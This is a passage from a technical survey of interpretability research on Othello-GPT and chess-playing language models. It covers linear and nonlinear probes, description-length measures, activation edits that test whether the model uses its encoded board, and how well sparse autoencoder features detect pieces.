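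where $S$ is the number of blocks and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the true label $y_j$ when its input is the activation $x_j$. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high. The other version, the variational code, charges directly for the precision with which Alice has to specify the probe's weights.

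Code length can differ substantially between cases with similar accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Probes on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers came close in accuracy to probes on the trained version (95.7% against 97.8%), but their code was about 50% longer.

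Sending an Othello board without a probe takes $64 \log_2 3$ bits, or about 101. Suppose two probes both eventually reduce this to 5 bits, but one must first train on 1,000 boards and the other on 50,000. If every board sent before then takes the full 101 bits, sending 100,000 boards takes about 0.6 million bits with the first probe and 5.3 million with the second, even though the two end up equally accurate. Total code length would therefore be a good way to compare a linear probe for owners with a nonlinear probe for colours, which reach similar accuracies with very different numbers of weights. The owner probe should have the shorter code. Each block of boards should consist of whole games, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and splitting them between blocks would make learning look faster than it is.

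Description length can't establish that the model computed the board state in full, because the probe may perform a simple final step, such as combining a piece's owner with whose turn it is, that adds little to the code length. Like accuracy, description length needs a baseline, such as the result for an untrained network or for boards made by a different flipping rule.

### The case for using the strongest probe

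Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as estimating how much information a representation carries about a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They therefore reject the idea that weaker probes are better. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also question why a test should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

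On this view, a large nonlinear probe is preferable for Othello, and Li's 98.3% is a better estimate than any linear colour score. But taken to its conclusion, the view makes the model almost irrelevant, because a perfect probe could recover the board from the move list. Pimentel and colleagues accept the equivalent result for language. They prove, under a mild assumption, that a model's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. They conclude that a perfect probe teaches us about language rather than about the representation.

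They suggest measuring the gain over a "control function" that throws away part of the representation. For Othello, the function could keep only the latest move and its number. With a perfect probe, the gain would then measure how much the earlier moves matter to the board, which is a fact about Othello rather than about the model. Real probes can also misestimate the gain. For Basque, they estimated that the activations of the language model BERT carried 0.06 bits less information about parts of speech than simple word vectors did. Their theory rules this out, and they attributed it to the difficulty of fitting probes on a finite training set.

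Pimentel and colleagues partly agree with Hewitt and Liang. They accept that a simple probe may reveal how easily later computation could use the information, and they urge researchers to define this ease of extraction properly. In Othello, ease of extraction is the quantity of interest because the total amount of information is known in advance. It is sensible to report accuracy for a range of probe sizes, as Li and colleagues did when they varied the number of hidden units at each layer.

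### Splitting the data by game

Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the individual pairs of activation and square to training. For a validation pair from the middle of a game, there is therefore a 96% chance that the training set contains the same square from the position immediately before or after it. Few squares change in a single move, so a probe with enough capacity could score well by matching each activation to a similar one from the same game.

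Leakage between the training and test sets probably didn't produce Li and colleagues' main result. A linear probe has 1,536 weights per square, too few to memorise a large set of games. The nonlinear probes had more capacity, but they still failed when trained on the untrained network, apparently with the same split, where leakage should also have helped. Leakage could still have raised the accuracies a little, and splitting by game would rule that out.

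Nanda and colleagues trained on 3,500,000 games, used 512 others to decide when to stop, and tested on 1,000 more. The separate test set matters because a score on the games used to decide when to stop is slightly optimistic. Chawla and colleagues also drew their 100,000 probe games independently of the model's training games, so their probes did not depend on activations from those games.

Even when the training and test sets contain different games, they share the same openings. Black has four first moves and White has three replies to each, so there are only 12 possible two-move openings, and a large training set will contain them all. Success on the first few moves could therefore come from memorisation, but later positions in random games hardly ever repeat.

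A linear probe scored 99.6% on unseen games, well above every sensible baseline. This is strong evidence that, in random legal games, the later layers of Othello-GPT hold the owner of almost every disc in a form that a weighted sum can read. Memorised games and disc placement cannot account for the score. We can't infer from the score whether the probe would work as well on games with a different mix of moves, or whether the model uses the board. A network that stored a perfect board but never used it could pass all of these controls.

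## Editing the encoded board to see whether the model uses it

Researchers test whether Othello-GPT uses the board it encodes by changing the encoded contents of a square while the model runs, without changing the input moves. If the later layers use the encoded board to predict the next move, the predictions should change to match the altered board.

### How the test works

Li and colleagues designed the test that most later studies have followed. Each case consists of a partial game, a square and new contents for that square.

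1. A program works out the real board, changes the chosen square and lists the $N$ moves that are legal on the altered board.
2. The model processes the original moves, and the researchers edit its activations at the latest move so that a probe reports the new contents.
3. The researchers take the $N$ moves that the edited model scores highest.
4. They count the moves on this list that are illegal on the altered board, plus the legal moves that are missing from it.

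In the C5, C6 position, for example, changing D5 from white to black makes D6 illegal and B7 and F3 legal. There are now five legal moves, so $N$ is 5. If the edit has no effect, the model's top five will be the four moves legal on the real board, including D6, and its fifth-ranked move. If the fifth move is B7 or F3, there are two errors, because D6 is wrong and one legal move is missing. Otherwise there are four, because the fifth move is also wrong and both B7 and F3 are missing.

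The list always has exactly $N$ moves, so every wrong move replaces a right one and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of cases have no errors.

No legal game leads to the altered board in this example, because White's move at C6 always flips D5. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases where a legal game could reach the altered board and 1,000 where none could. The unreachable boards are the stricter test because the model cannot have learned in training which moves usually follow them.

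### Two ways to change a square

Li and colleagues edit a square by reversing the way researchers train a probe. They hold their nonlinear probe $p$ fixed and adjust the activation $x$ until the probe reads the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the chosen square and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. They repeat the step several times. They also tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but this didn't clearly help. In that comparison, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its weight.

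They make this change at a starting layer and again at every later layer, but only at the latest move. They repeat it because attention in each later layer also reads the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. In one of their examples, they flipped the disc on C4, and a probe on the next layer showed the original colour again. After they repeated the edit in a few more layers, the model stopped restoring the original colour. Starting at layer 4, and so editing five layers, worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that had not yet formed a reliable board, while starting much later left the model too little computation to respond to the edit.

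Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,c},$$

where $w_{s,c}$ is the direction that a linear probe has learned for contents $c$ on square $s$. Adding the "mine" direction for D5 turns an opposing disc there into one of the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction erases it.

The two methods are closely related. For a linear probe that gives probability $p_c$ to contents $c$, one gradient step works out as

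$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{c} (y_c - p_c)\, w_{s,c},$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the target contents and 0 otherwise. If the probe is 98% sure that the disc on D5 is "yours" and the target is "mine", the step adds almost the full "mine" direction and subtracts almost the full "yours" direction. As the probe's estimate approaches the target, the steps shrink to nothing. Nanda and colleagues' edit keeps only the target's direction and fixes its size in advance. With a nonlinear probe, the direction also depends on $x$, so Li and colleagues have to recompute it at every step.

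Nanda's earlier post used a third version, which multiplies the activation's component along the line from "yours" to "mine" by $-X$. For a unit vector $u$ along that line, the edit is $x' = x - (1+X)(u \cdot x)\,u$. The size of this edit depends on how strongly the activation encodes the disc, whereas adding a fixed multiple of a direction moves every activation the same distance.

### How well the edits work

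The last column of the table follows from errors coming in pairs. "No edit" means scoring the unedited model's moves against the altered board.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit | Cases with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | at least 94% |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | at least 97% |
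| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 | at least 95% |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 | at least 99% |
| Remove the "flipped" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 | at least 76% |

The simple addition works as well as the gradient method for flipping discs and somewhat better for erasing them, where the gradient method averages 0.11 errors. Erasing is a hard test because the move that filled the square is still in the input, so the model has to predict moves for a board that contradicts the move list.

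The last row concerns the directions that identify discs flipped by the latest move. Nanda and colleagues picked one such disc at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction, as though the move had not flipped it. This removed about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for an ordinary flip. But a disc that the opponent has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so "flipped" implies "yours". A probe for flips has therefore probably learned some of the "yours" direction, and subtracting the "flipped" direction may be a weak version of the ordinary flip. Researchers could test whether the model uses flips separately by removing the part of the "flipped" direction that lies along "yours" and repeating the edit with the remainder.

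Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell, to find out which squares matter to that move. For the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that make the move legal. When a move flips several discs in a line, only the one next to the new disc had an effect. This matches the rules, because if a disc further along the line changed colour, the nearest disc would still lie between two of the player's own. When a move flips discs along two lines, changing one line did not cancel the move, which is also correct because one line is enough to make the move legal. The model trained on championship games responded to many other squares as well, as expected if it also predicts which moves are good.

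These patterns are stronger evidence than the average error that the model uses the encoded board, because an edit that damaged the model generally would also affect squares other than those the rules make relevant.

### The layers at which edits work

Because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited many layers, their averages don't show which layers use the board. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They chose two legal moves at a given point in a game, played one, and edited the activation so that a linear probe would read the board that the other move leads to. They then compared the model's move scores with its scores when the other move is actually played. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the linear probe was close to its highest accuracy there.

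Two later studies, each with newly trained models, located the board in nearly the same layers. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replaced the whole activation with one computed from a different game's board. Over about 28,000 such edits, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when the edit was made after layer 4 or 5, whereas probe accuracy peaked after layer 6. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, also found that single-layer edits work best after layers 4 and 5 and fail from layer 6 onward. They conclude that the early layers gather information from previous moves, the middle layers represent the board, and the later layers compute the legal moves from that board without using the move history.

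Late edits fail, which is further evidence that the successful edits change the model's moves by changing its encoded board. A direction added to the residual stream after layer 4 is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. If it directly raised the scores of certain moves, adding it after layer 7 should work just as well. It doesn't, so the layers in between must compute something from it.

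Results from shallow models are harder to interpret. Hazineh and colleagues found that a model with one layer and one attention head predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes can read much of the board from one-layer models too, but editing it doesn't steer the predictions, so they conclude that shallow models don't use the board causally. However, a one-layer model's only layer is also its last, and edits at the last layer fail in the 8-layer model too. After that point, the model only converts the activation into move scores by weighted sums, which cannot in general determine whether any of several lines flanks a disc. The one-layer model might still use a rough board between its attention step and its MLP, and testing this would require an edit there. A model with four layers and one head gave results similar to the full-sized model's, so the minimum size for a usable board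 seems to be small.

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, and they suggest two possible reasons. Later layers may still read information that earlier ones wrote before the edit, or they may compensate for the edit, as happens in some language models when researchers disable part of a layer. An edit that fails at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of the board there, because the next layer may have restored the original state. But repeating the edit at every layer keeps overriding the network's computation, so success might depend on conditions that never occur in an ordinary run.

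Baldwin's results reduce this worry. In one example, a single edit after layer 4 flipped two discs at once, and the model then gave roughly equal probability to the moves legal on the new board and almost none to the others. The remaining layers processed the altered board without further help. Brodjian and colleagues got similar results from single edits on 1,000 cases, using a stricter measure than the top $N$ moves. Their Edit Index compares the predicted probabilities with the correct ones for the original and altered boards, counting only squares whose legality changes:

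$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}} + d_{\text{altered}}},$$

where each $d$ is the distance from the prediction to the correct answer for that board. The index is $-1$ for a perfect match with the original board and $+1$ for a perfect match with the altered one. The unedited model scored $-0.93$, and an edit through a linear probe raised this to $+0.82$, which puts the prediction about ten times closer to the altered board's legal moves than to the original's.

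Baldwin also edited the model's representation of whose turn it is. Adding the "black to play" direction after layer 1, on a turn that was really White's, didn't change the board that the probe read there. But over the next few layers, the model built a board with most of the owners reversed, and its predictions were right for Black except for two illegal moves. The model therefore seems to use the turn to compute owners, as the earlier finding that it stores "mine" and "yours" suggests.

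### Whether a successful edit shows use

Harding's criterion for use requires that an edit change the output in the expected way while leaving other information in the activation roughly the same. The Othello edits clearly meet the first condition. The second is harder to establish, because a strong edit may push the activation well outside the range the model normally produces. The model's response would then show how it handles unusual activations, which may differ from how it behaves in a normal game.

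Davis and colleagues tested for this in chess. In almost 500,000 cases, they removed a piece from the encoded board by subtracting its probe direction, scaled to half the length of the normalised activation. Much smaller edits did little, and edits ten times as large made the model produce nonsense. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length as the probe edit. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vectors but only 0.05% with the probe edit, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the effect.

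They also tried adding the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game, at the same scale. The model then gave only 55.0% of its probability to moves legal on the original board and 62.0% to moves legal on the later one. They conclude that this kind of edit carries too much information. But they added the later activation to the current one instead of replacing it, so the result mixed two positions, and low percentages for both are unsurprising.

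The main result of Davis and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model uses the encoded board than it first appears. After the probe edit, 88.8% of the probability went to moves that are legal without the removed piece, compared with 41.0% for the unedited model. As with Karvonen's edits, stopping the model from moving the removed piece would account for much of the rise. The model's most probable move, which the removal makes impossible, had about 60% of the probability, so deleting it from the output and rescaling the rest would score close to 100% without using any encoded board. In Othello, by contrast, most edits also make new moves legal, and deleting a move would not add those to the model's predictions.

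Davis and colleagues report a score of 41% for edits built from autoencoder features. This is barely higher than the same baseline, the score with no edit, so those edits did almost nothing. Davis and colleagues suggest that their autoencoders often combine unrelated pieces of information in one feature because that makes the activations easier to reconstruct.

*MetaOthello* raises the question of how exact an edit has to be. Chawla and colleagues trained single models on games from two sets of rules, including one model on ordinary Othello and a variant called DelFlank. DelFlank has a different starting board, lets players place a disc next to any of their own, and removes flanked discs instead of flipping them. They trained separate board probes for each game. The matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, yet directions from one game's probes edited the other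 game's boards nearly as well as that game's own. They take this as evidence that the model uses one shared board representation for both games.

The edits may also be too strong to reveal the difference. A vector with a cosine of 0.67 to the correct direction still pushes the activation 67% as far along that direction, and 74% as far along a perpendicular one. Chawla and colleagues added five times the probe vector at all eight layers, and they acknowledge that this strength is not fully optimised and that editing every layer may be excessive. If two thirds of the push is enough to flip a square, a borrowed direction will work whether or not the model treats the two as equivalent. Researchers could check this by weakening the edits until they start to fail. If the borrowed direction works only through its overlap with the correct one, it should need about 1.5 times the strength that the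 correct one needs. The two sets of directions are still far more alike than chance, since unrelated ones would have a cosine near 0.03.

Chawla and colleagues also found that a model's predictions can change systematically with almost no change to the decoded board. A second model learned both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. When they added a direction that distinguishes the two games at layer 5, the model shifted towards moves that are legal in NoMidFlip. The accuracy of the NoMidFlip board probes hardly changed, even on squares where the two games' boards differ. The model's moves therefore depend on its representation of which game is being played, as well as on the board. An edit aimed at the board could in principle change the model's moves by altering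 another property of this kind, so researchers should also run probes for other properties after the edit.

Even a perfectly targeted edit shows only that the model responds to changes in its encoded board. It doesn't establish that the illegal moves the model makes without edits come from errors in that board.

### Why a direction that reads well can write badly

A linear probe learns whatever weights predict the label best, and the best direction for reading a square may not be the direction along which the model writes it. A small example shows the difference. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the disc on A1 is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, let $b$ be the same for B2, and suppose two entries of the activation are

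$$x_1 = a - b, \qquad x_2 = b.$$

The perfect probe for A1 is $x_1 + x_2$, so its direction is $(1, 1)$. To change A1 from yours to mine, $a$ has to rise by 2, and the correct edit adds $(2, 0)$. Adding the probe's direction $(1, 1)$ also raises the probe's output by 2, but it raises $x_2$ by 1, which moves B2 halfway from yours to mine.

Baldwin flipped A1 from white to black, which should not have affected any legal move, but the edit also turned B2 black in the decoded board. The model then gave low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one with B2 changed. The edit failed, but this is consistent with the model using the board, since the prediction matched the board that the edit produced. Baldwin could not tell whether the model itself mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

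One remedy is to consider all the squares at once. If $W$ contains the whole probe's weights, its pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ gives the smallest change to the activation that moves every reading to its target. Brodjian and colleagues use this for their linear edits:

$$x' = x + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^{*} - f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the probe's reading and $s^{*}$ is the desired one. With $\alpha = 1$, the probe reads the target exactly. This prevents spillover only as far as the probe can detect it, and the model may still respond differently from the probe. In another of their experiments, the model predicted what an observer would see of two moving discs. An edit of this kind made the probe report the new position of a disc perfectly, but the predicted image hardly changed.

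Other work has found the same gap outside board games between how well probes read a state and how well they edit it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studied a model of taxi routes and edited its encoded position at one layer. Edits based on the difference between average activations at the old and new intersections produced the right next move in 93.0% of cases, compared with at most 59.0% for probe directions and 8.0% for directions from random intersections. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the largest effect on later layers. This lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and made edits with them much more effective.

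A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a board. To tell whether an edit fails because the direction is bad or because the model doesn't use the board, Brodjian and colleagues also trained an inverse map, a small network that turns a board into an activation that replaces the model's own. It learns from ordinary pairs of boards and activations, and its training data don't include the moves that an edit should produce. They tested it on Othello and three variants with simpler rules. In two variants, a disc may go next to any of the player's own discs ("adjacent placement"). The probe scores in the table give the share of a constant guess's errors that a linear probe removes, and the last three columns give the Edit Index.

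| Rules | Probe on the moves alone | Probe on the model | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

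The second row shows that an editable board can exist even when edits through probes mostly fail. In the last row, every edit fails even though every probe is perfect. Without flips, ordinary placement fills the same checkerboard pattern in every game, so each square always receives the same colour. The model can then predict the legal moves from which squares are full, without storing colours separately.

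The third row is harder to interpret. Legal moves in that variant depend on who owns which discs, and the model predicts them well, so it must use this information in some form. But if discs never flip, each disc belongs to whoever placed it, and the model may work out ownership from earlier moves when needed instead of assembling a board. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map on a single point in the game, its edits succeeded with an index of +0.86, so part of the difficulty was finding one map that works at every stage. They suggest that complicated rules leave a model fewer alternatives to storing the full board. On this view, edits work so well in Othello partly because discs flip constantly.

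### Late games, where the moves can come before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the order is sometimes reversed, and Nanda and colleagues found that this became more common as the game went on. To find where the correct moves appeared, they applied the model's final conversion into move scores to each layer's activations and took the first layer at which the top $N$ moves were all legal.

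But they found that edits still work late in the game. In 1,000 cases after move 30, the average error was 0.112 with an edit and 1.988 without one. The later layers can evidently turn an altered board into the right moves even at this stage, when the model often has the right moves before it has a correct board.

Nanda and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have several mechanisms for predicting moves, including simple late-game rules that depend only on, for example, which squares are empty and whether they are next to certain discs. Or it may make a rough prediction with simple rules in the early layers and refine it using the encoded board in later layers. The gradual improvement in its predictions across layers fits the second explanation. Over whole games, the top-ranked move is illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 1, 7.9% after layer 4 and 0.1% after layer 8.

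The two explanations differ on how much the board contributes in an ordinary late game. Edits can't decide between them because they replace a correct board with a different one. If the simple rules and the board normally agree, the edit creates a conflict, and the low error only shows that the model follows the board when the two disagree. The simple rules might still be enough in normal play. A more direct test would remove the information about owners in late positions without replacing it. If the predictions stayed accurate, the board would be a backup there, and if they got much worse, the model would depend on it.

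Hazineh and colleagues found that their single-layer edits became less effective late in the game, and they suspect that the model then relies on surface statistics. This seems to conflict with the average of 0.112 errors, but Nanda and colleagues edited many layers towards the altered board. If the encoded board normally has little influence on the model's output late in the game, one edit could fail while repeated edits work. The two studies also measured success differently, so a proper comparison would need to test both kinds of edit on the same late positions and score them the same way.

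## Single features as piece detectors

Linear probes need labels, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations alone, so none of them is guaranteed to correspond to a piece on a square. When researchers report that a feature stands for "knight on f3", they may mean it strictly or loosely.

Let $\phi(x) = 1$ when the feature is active on activation $x$, and let $g = 1$ when there is a knight on f3. The loose claim is only that the feature has high precision:

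$$P(g = 1 \mid \phi = 1) \ge 0.95.$$

The strict claim also requires the feature's recall, $P(\phi = 1 \mid g = 1)$, to be close to 1. A feature that is active only in one popular opening, after White's knight has moved to f3, would satisfy the loose claim but not the strict one.

### Nine of 180 board features

In 2024, Huben and colleagues ran a test close to the strict one on an Othello model and found that a sparse autoencoder had learned only 9 of 180 board features. (Cao and colleagues cite this among evidence that autoencoders recover board states, although the result is mostly negative.)

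A feature's AUROC for a property is the probability that the feature is more active in a randomly chosen position with the property than in one without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each of the 64 squares can be "mine", "yours" or "empty", which makes 192 combinations. A combination counted as found if at least one feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it. Linear probes on the same layer exceeded 0.9 for 180 combinations. The other 12 were for the four centre squares, which are never empty.

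All nine successful features detected empty squares. The best feature for detecting a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner square, while the best for a non-corner square reached 0.83. These results match the difficulty of the labels, since emptiness is the easiest to work out and a disc in a corner can never flip.

The model was fairly weak. Huben and colleagues trained it on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal. Linear probes on it misclassified 10% of squares, compared with less than 1% for Li's model. However, another group trained autoencoders on Li's model and reported very similar results. Huben and colleagues later raised their count to 33 by using earlier layers and an autoencoder with separate weights for detecting a feature and writing it back.

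An AUROC above 0.9 is hard for a sparse feature to reach. If a feature is active in a share $r$ of the positions where the property holds, its AUROC cannot exceed $(1 + r)/2$, because in the rest it is zero and can at best tie with positions where the property does not hold. To exceed 0.9, it must therefore be active in more than 80% of the positions where the property holds. The average feature in this autoencoder was active in 12% of positions, while a given square holds one of the player's own discs in roughly a quarter of them. A feature of average activity could be active in at most about half of those cases, so its AUROC would stay below 0.9 even if it were never active elsewhere.

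Passing doesn't guarantee high precision either. Suppose a feature's activations follow two bell curves of equal width, one for positions with the property and one for positions without it, and the AUROC is 0.9. With the best threshold, F1 is about 0.82 if the property holds in half of all positions, but only about 0.56 if it holds in 10% of them.

### Why an autoencoder may prefer combinations

Other researchers replied that single squares may not be the natural units of the model's computation. Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, which depend on lines of discs. One feature that Huben and colleagues examined was active when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 did. The feature is easy to describe but is a poor detector for any one of those squares.

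The reply explains why a low count is weak evidence against the model representing the board. It doesn't show that the model ignores single squares, since linear probes can read their states and edits along the probe directions change the predicted moves. Huben and colleagues' result therefore still matters for discovering a model's concepts without labels, because an autoencoder can learn many interpretable features and still miss a set of directions that the model has and that people would want to find.

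Another reply concerns the way researchers train autoencoders. A standard sparse autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. Each feature's direction has length one. Suppose the model encodes "pawn on e4" and "knight on f3" along perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present. Two separate features rebuild their sum with strengths of 1 and 1, at a price of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same sum with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, at a price of about $1.41\lambda$. For $n$ pieces that appear together, the price falls from $n\lambda$ to $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda$, so an autoencoder with features to spare gains by learning common groups of pieces.

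Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their example is a feature for "red triangle" in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle". They also describe feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a general one, and feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding in cases that a narrower one covers. In chess, absorption could produce a feature for "knight on f3, except when there is a pawn on e4". All three effects lower the recall of single features, and Bussmann and colleagues expect them to worsen as autoencoders grow.

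If this account is right, the information about each square should still be present but spread over many features. A test that combines features should then succeed where a test of single features fails.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, defined one score for single features and another for combinations of features. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Li's Othello-GPT and more than 500 on Karvonen's 8-layer chess model. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 features and used activations from after layer 6.

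A board state property is a function $g$ that gives 1 or 0 for any board. For pieces on squares, chess has $64 \times 12 = 768$ such properties and Othello has $64 \times 2 = 128$, because Karvonen and colleagues leave out "empty". To turn a feature into a detector, they compare its strength with a fraction $t$ of the highest strength it reaches on the dataset:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ if } f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

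At $t = 0$ the detector fires whenever the feature is active at all. Among the thresholds tested, from 0 to 0.9, the best was usually 0.2 or lower.

Coverage applies the strict test. For each property, it takes the F1 score of the best single feature and then averages over the set $G$ of all properties:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t} \max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t}; g).$$

A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a feature that detects it perfectly. (The formula allows a different threshold for each property, but the accompanying text describes choosing the one threshold that gives the best overall score. The formula's version can only be higher.)

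Board reconstruction applies the loose test and then combines the features that pass. On 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues find the set $H_g$ of features with a precision of at least 0.95 for property $g$. On 1,000 other games, they predict that $g$ holds whenever any of these features fires:

$$\hat{g}(x) = 1 \text{ if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for some } i \in H_g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

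The predictions for all properties make up a board $\hat{B}_t(x)$. They compute its F1 score against the true board $B(x)$ and average over the set $D$ of test positions:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t} F_1(\hat{B}_t(x); B(x)).$$

Taken literally, this formula picks the best threshold for each test board after comparing the prediction with the right answer. Choosing a single threshold on the training games would be fairer.

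An autoencoder with no high-precision features predicts no pieces anywhere, so it scores zero when empty squares are left out. If they counted, it would get about half of an Othello board right and more than half of a chess board. A piece predicted on an empty square still counts as a false positive.

Karvonen and colleagues also use only positions just before White's move. In these positions, "my knight" and "white knight" mean the same thing, so the scores cannot show which of the two a feature detects. For example, one of their chess features is active for a knight on e2 when Black is about to move and for a knight on e7 when White is. They suggest that it detects an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. In positions before White's move, it would look like a detector for a black knight on e7.

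### How ten poor detectors can rebuild a property

Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions. A feature fires in 40 positions, and in 39 of them the knight is there. Its precision is $39/40 = 0.975$, so it passes the 0.95 rule. Its recall is $39/400$, or about 0.10, and its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 39}{40 + 400} \approx 0.18.$$

Suppose the autoencoder has ten such features, each of which fires in a different set of 40 positions. One might respond to a common opening and another to a castled king behind the knight. Together they fire in 400 positions and are right in 390. The combined detector's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.975. Coverage counts only the best single feature, so this property's contribution stays at 0.18.

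The features need to complement each other. If all ten fired in the same 39 correct positions, and each made its one mistake in a different position, the combined detector would fire 49 times and be right 39 times. Its precision would fall to 0.80 and its recall would not improve. Features that each pass the 0.95 rule can therefore fail it when combined. The reconstruction score reflects such failures because Karvonen and colleagues score the rebuilt board on separate games.

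One feature can also count towards several properties. A feature that is active only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 has high precision for both.

### What the autoencoders scored

Karvonen and colleagues report the best score any of their autoencoders achieved. They compare it with the scores of linear probes on the trained network and of autoencoders trained on a network with random weights.

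| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction is far higher than coverage in both games, as expected from the argument about combinations. Karvonen and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that many of their features detect configurations of several pieces with high precision. An autoencoder can therefore have few features for single squares and still determine nearly the whole board, so their result is compatible with Huben and colleagues' count of 9 in 180. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the training also differed. Karvonen and colleagues used up to eight times as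 many features as Huben and colleagues and about 14 times as many activations (300 million).

(An appendix gives lower scores for the best chess autoencoders on what appear to be the same properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

The coverage of 0.52 in Othello is less impressive than it looks. A feature that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of positions where the property holds, so its F1 is

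$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

The chess coverage of 0.48 is better evidence of real piece detectors than the slightly higher Othello figure, because a feature that is always active would score much higher in Othello than in chess. An Othello board holds 34 discs on average, so a given square holds a disc of a given owner in about 27% of positions, and a single always-active feature would give a coverage of about 0.4. The autoencoder on the random network scored only 0.27, which suggests that it had no such feature. Adding one would have raised its coverage by more than 0.1 without adding any information about the board. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once, so an always-active feature would score below 0.08.

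Averages also don't show how much the detectors vary from property to property. A coverage of about 0.5 could mean that half of the properties have perfect detectors and the rest have none, or that every property has a mediocre one. A strict claim about a particular square requires the F1 score for that square.

The reconstruction scores are much harder to attribute to trivial features. An always-active feature has a precision of about 0.27 for a typical Othello property, so the 0.95 rule excludes it. The random network's score of 0.08 is about what detecting only the latest move would achieve. The disc just placed always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so this detector would never be wrong, but after move $t$ it would find only one of $t + 4$ discs. Its F1 would be $2/(t+5)$, which averages about 0.085 over the positions before White's moves. The trained network's score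 of 0.95 requires information about nearly every disc on the board.

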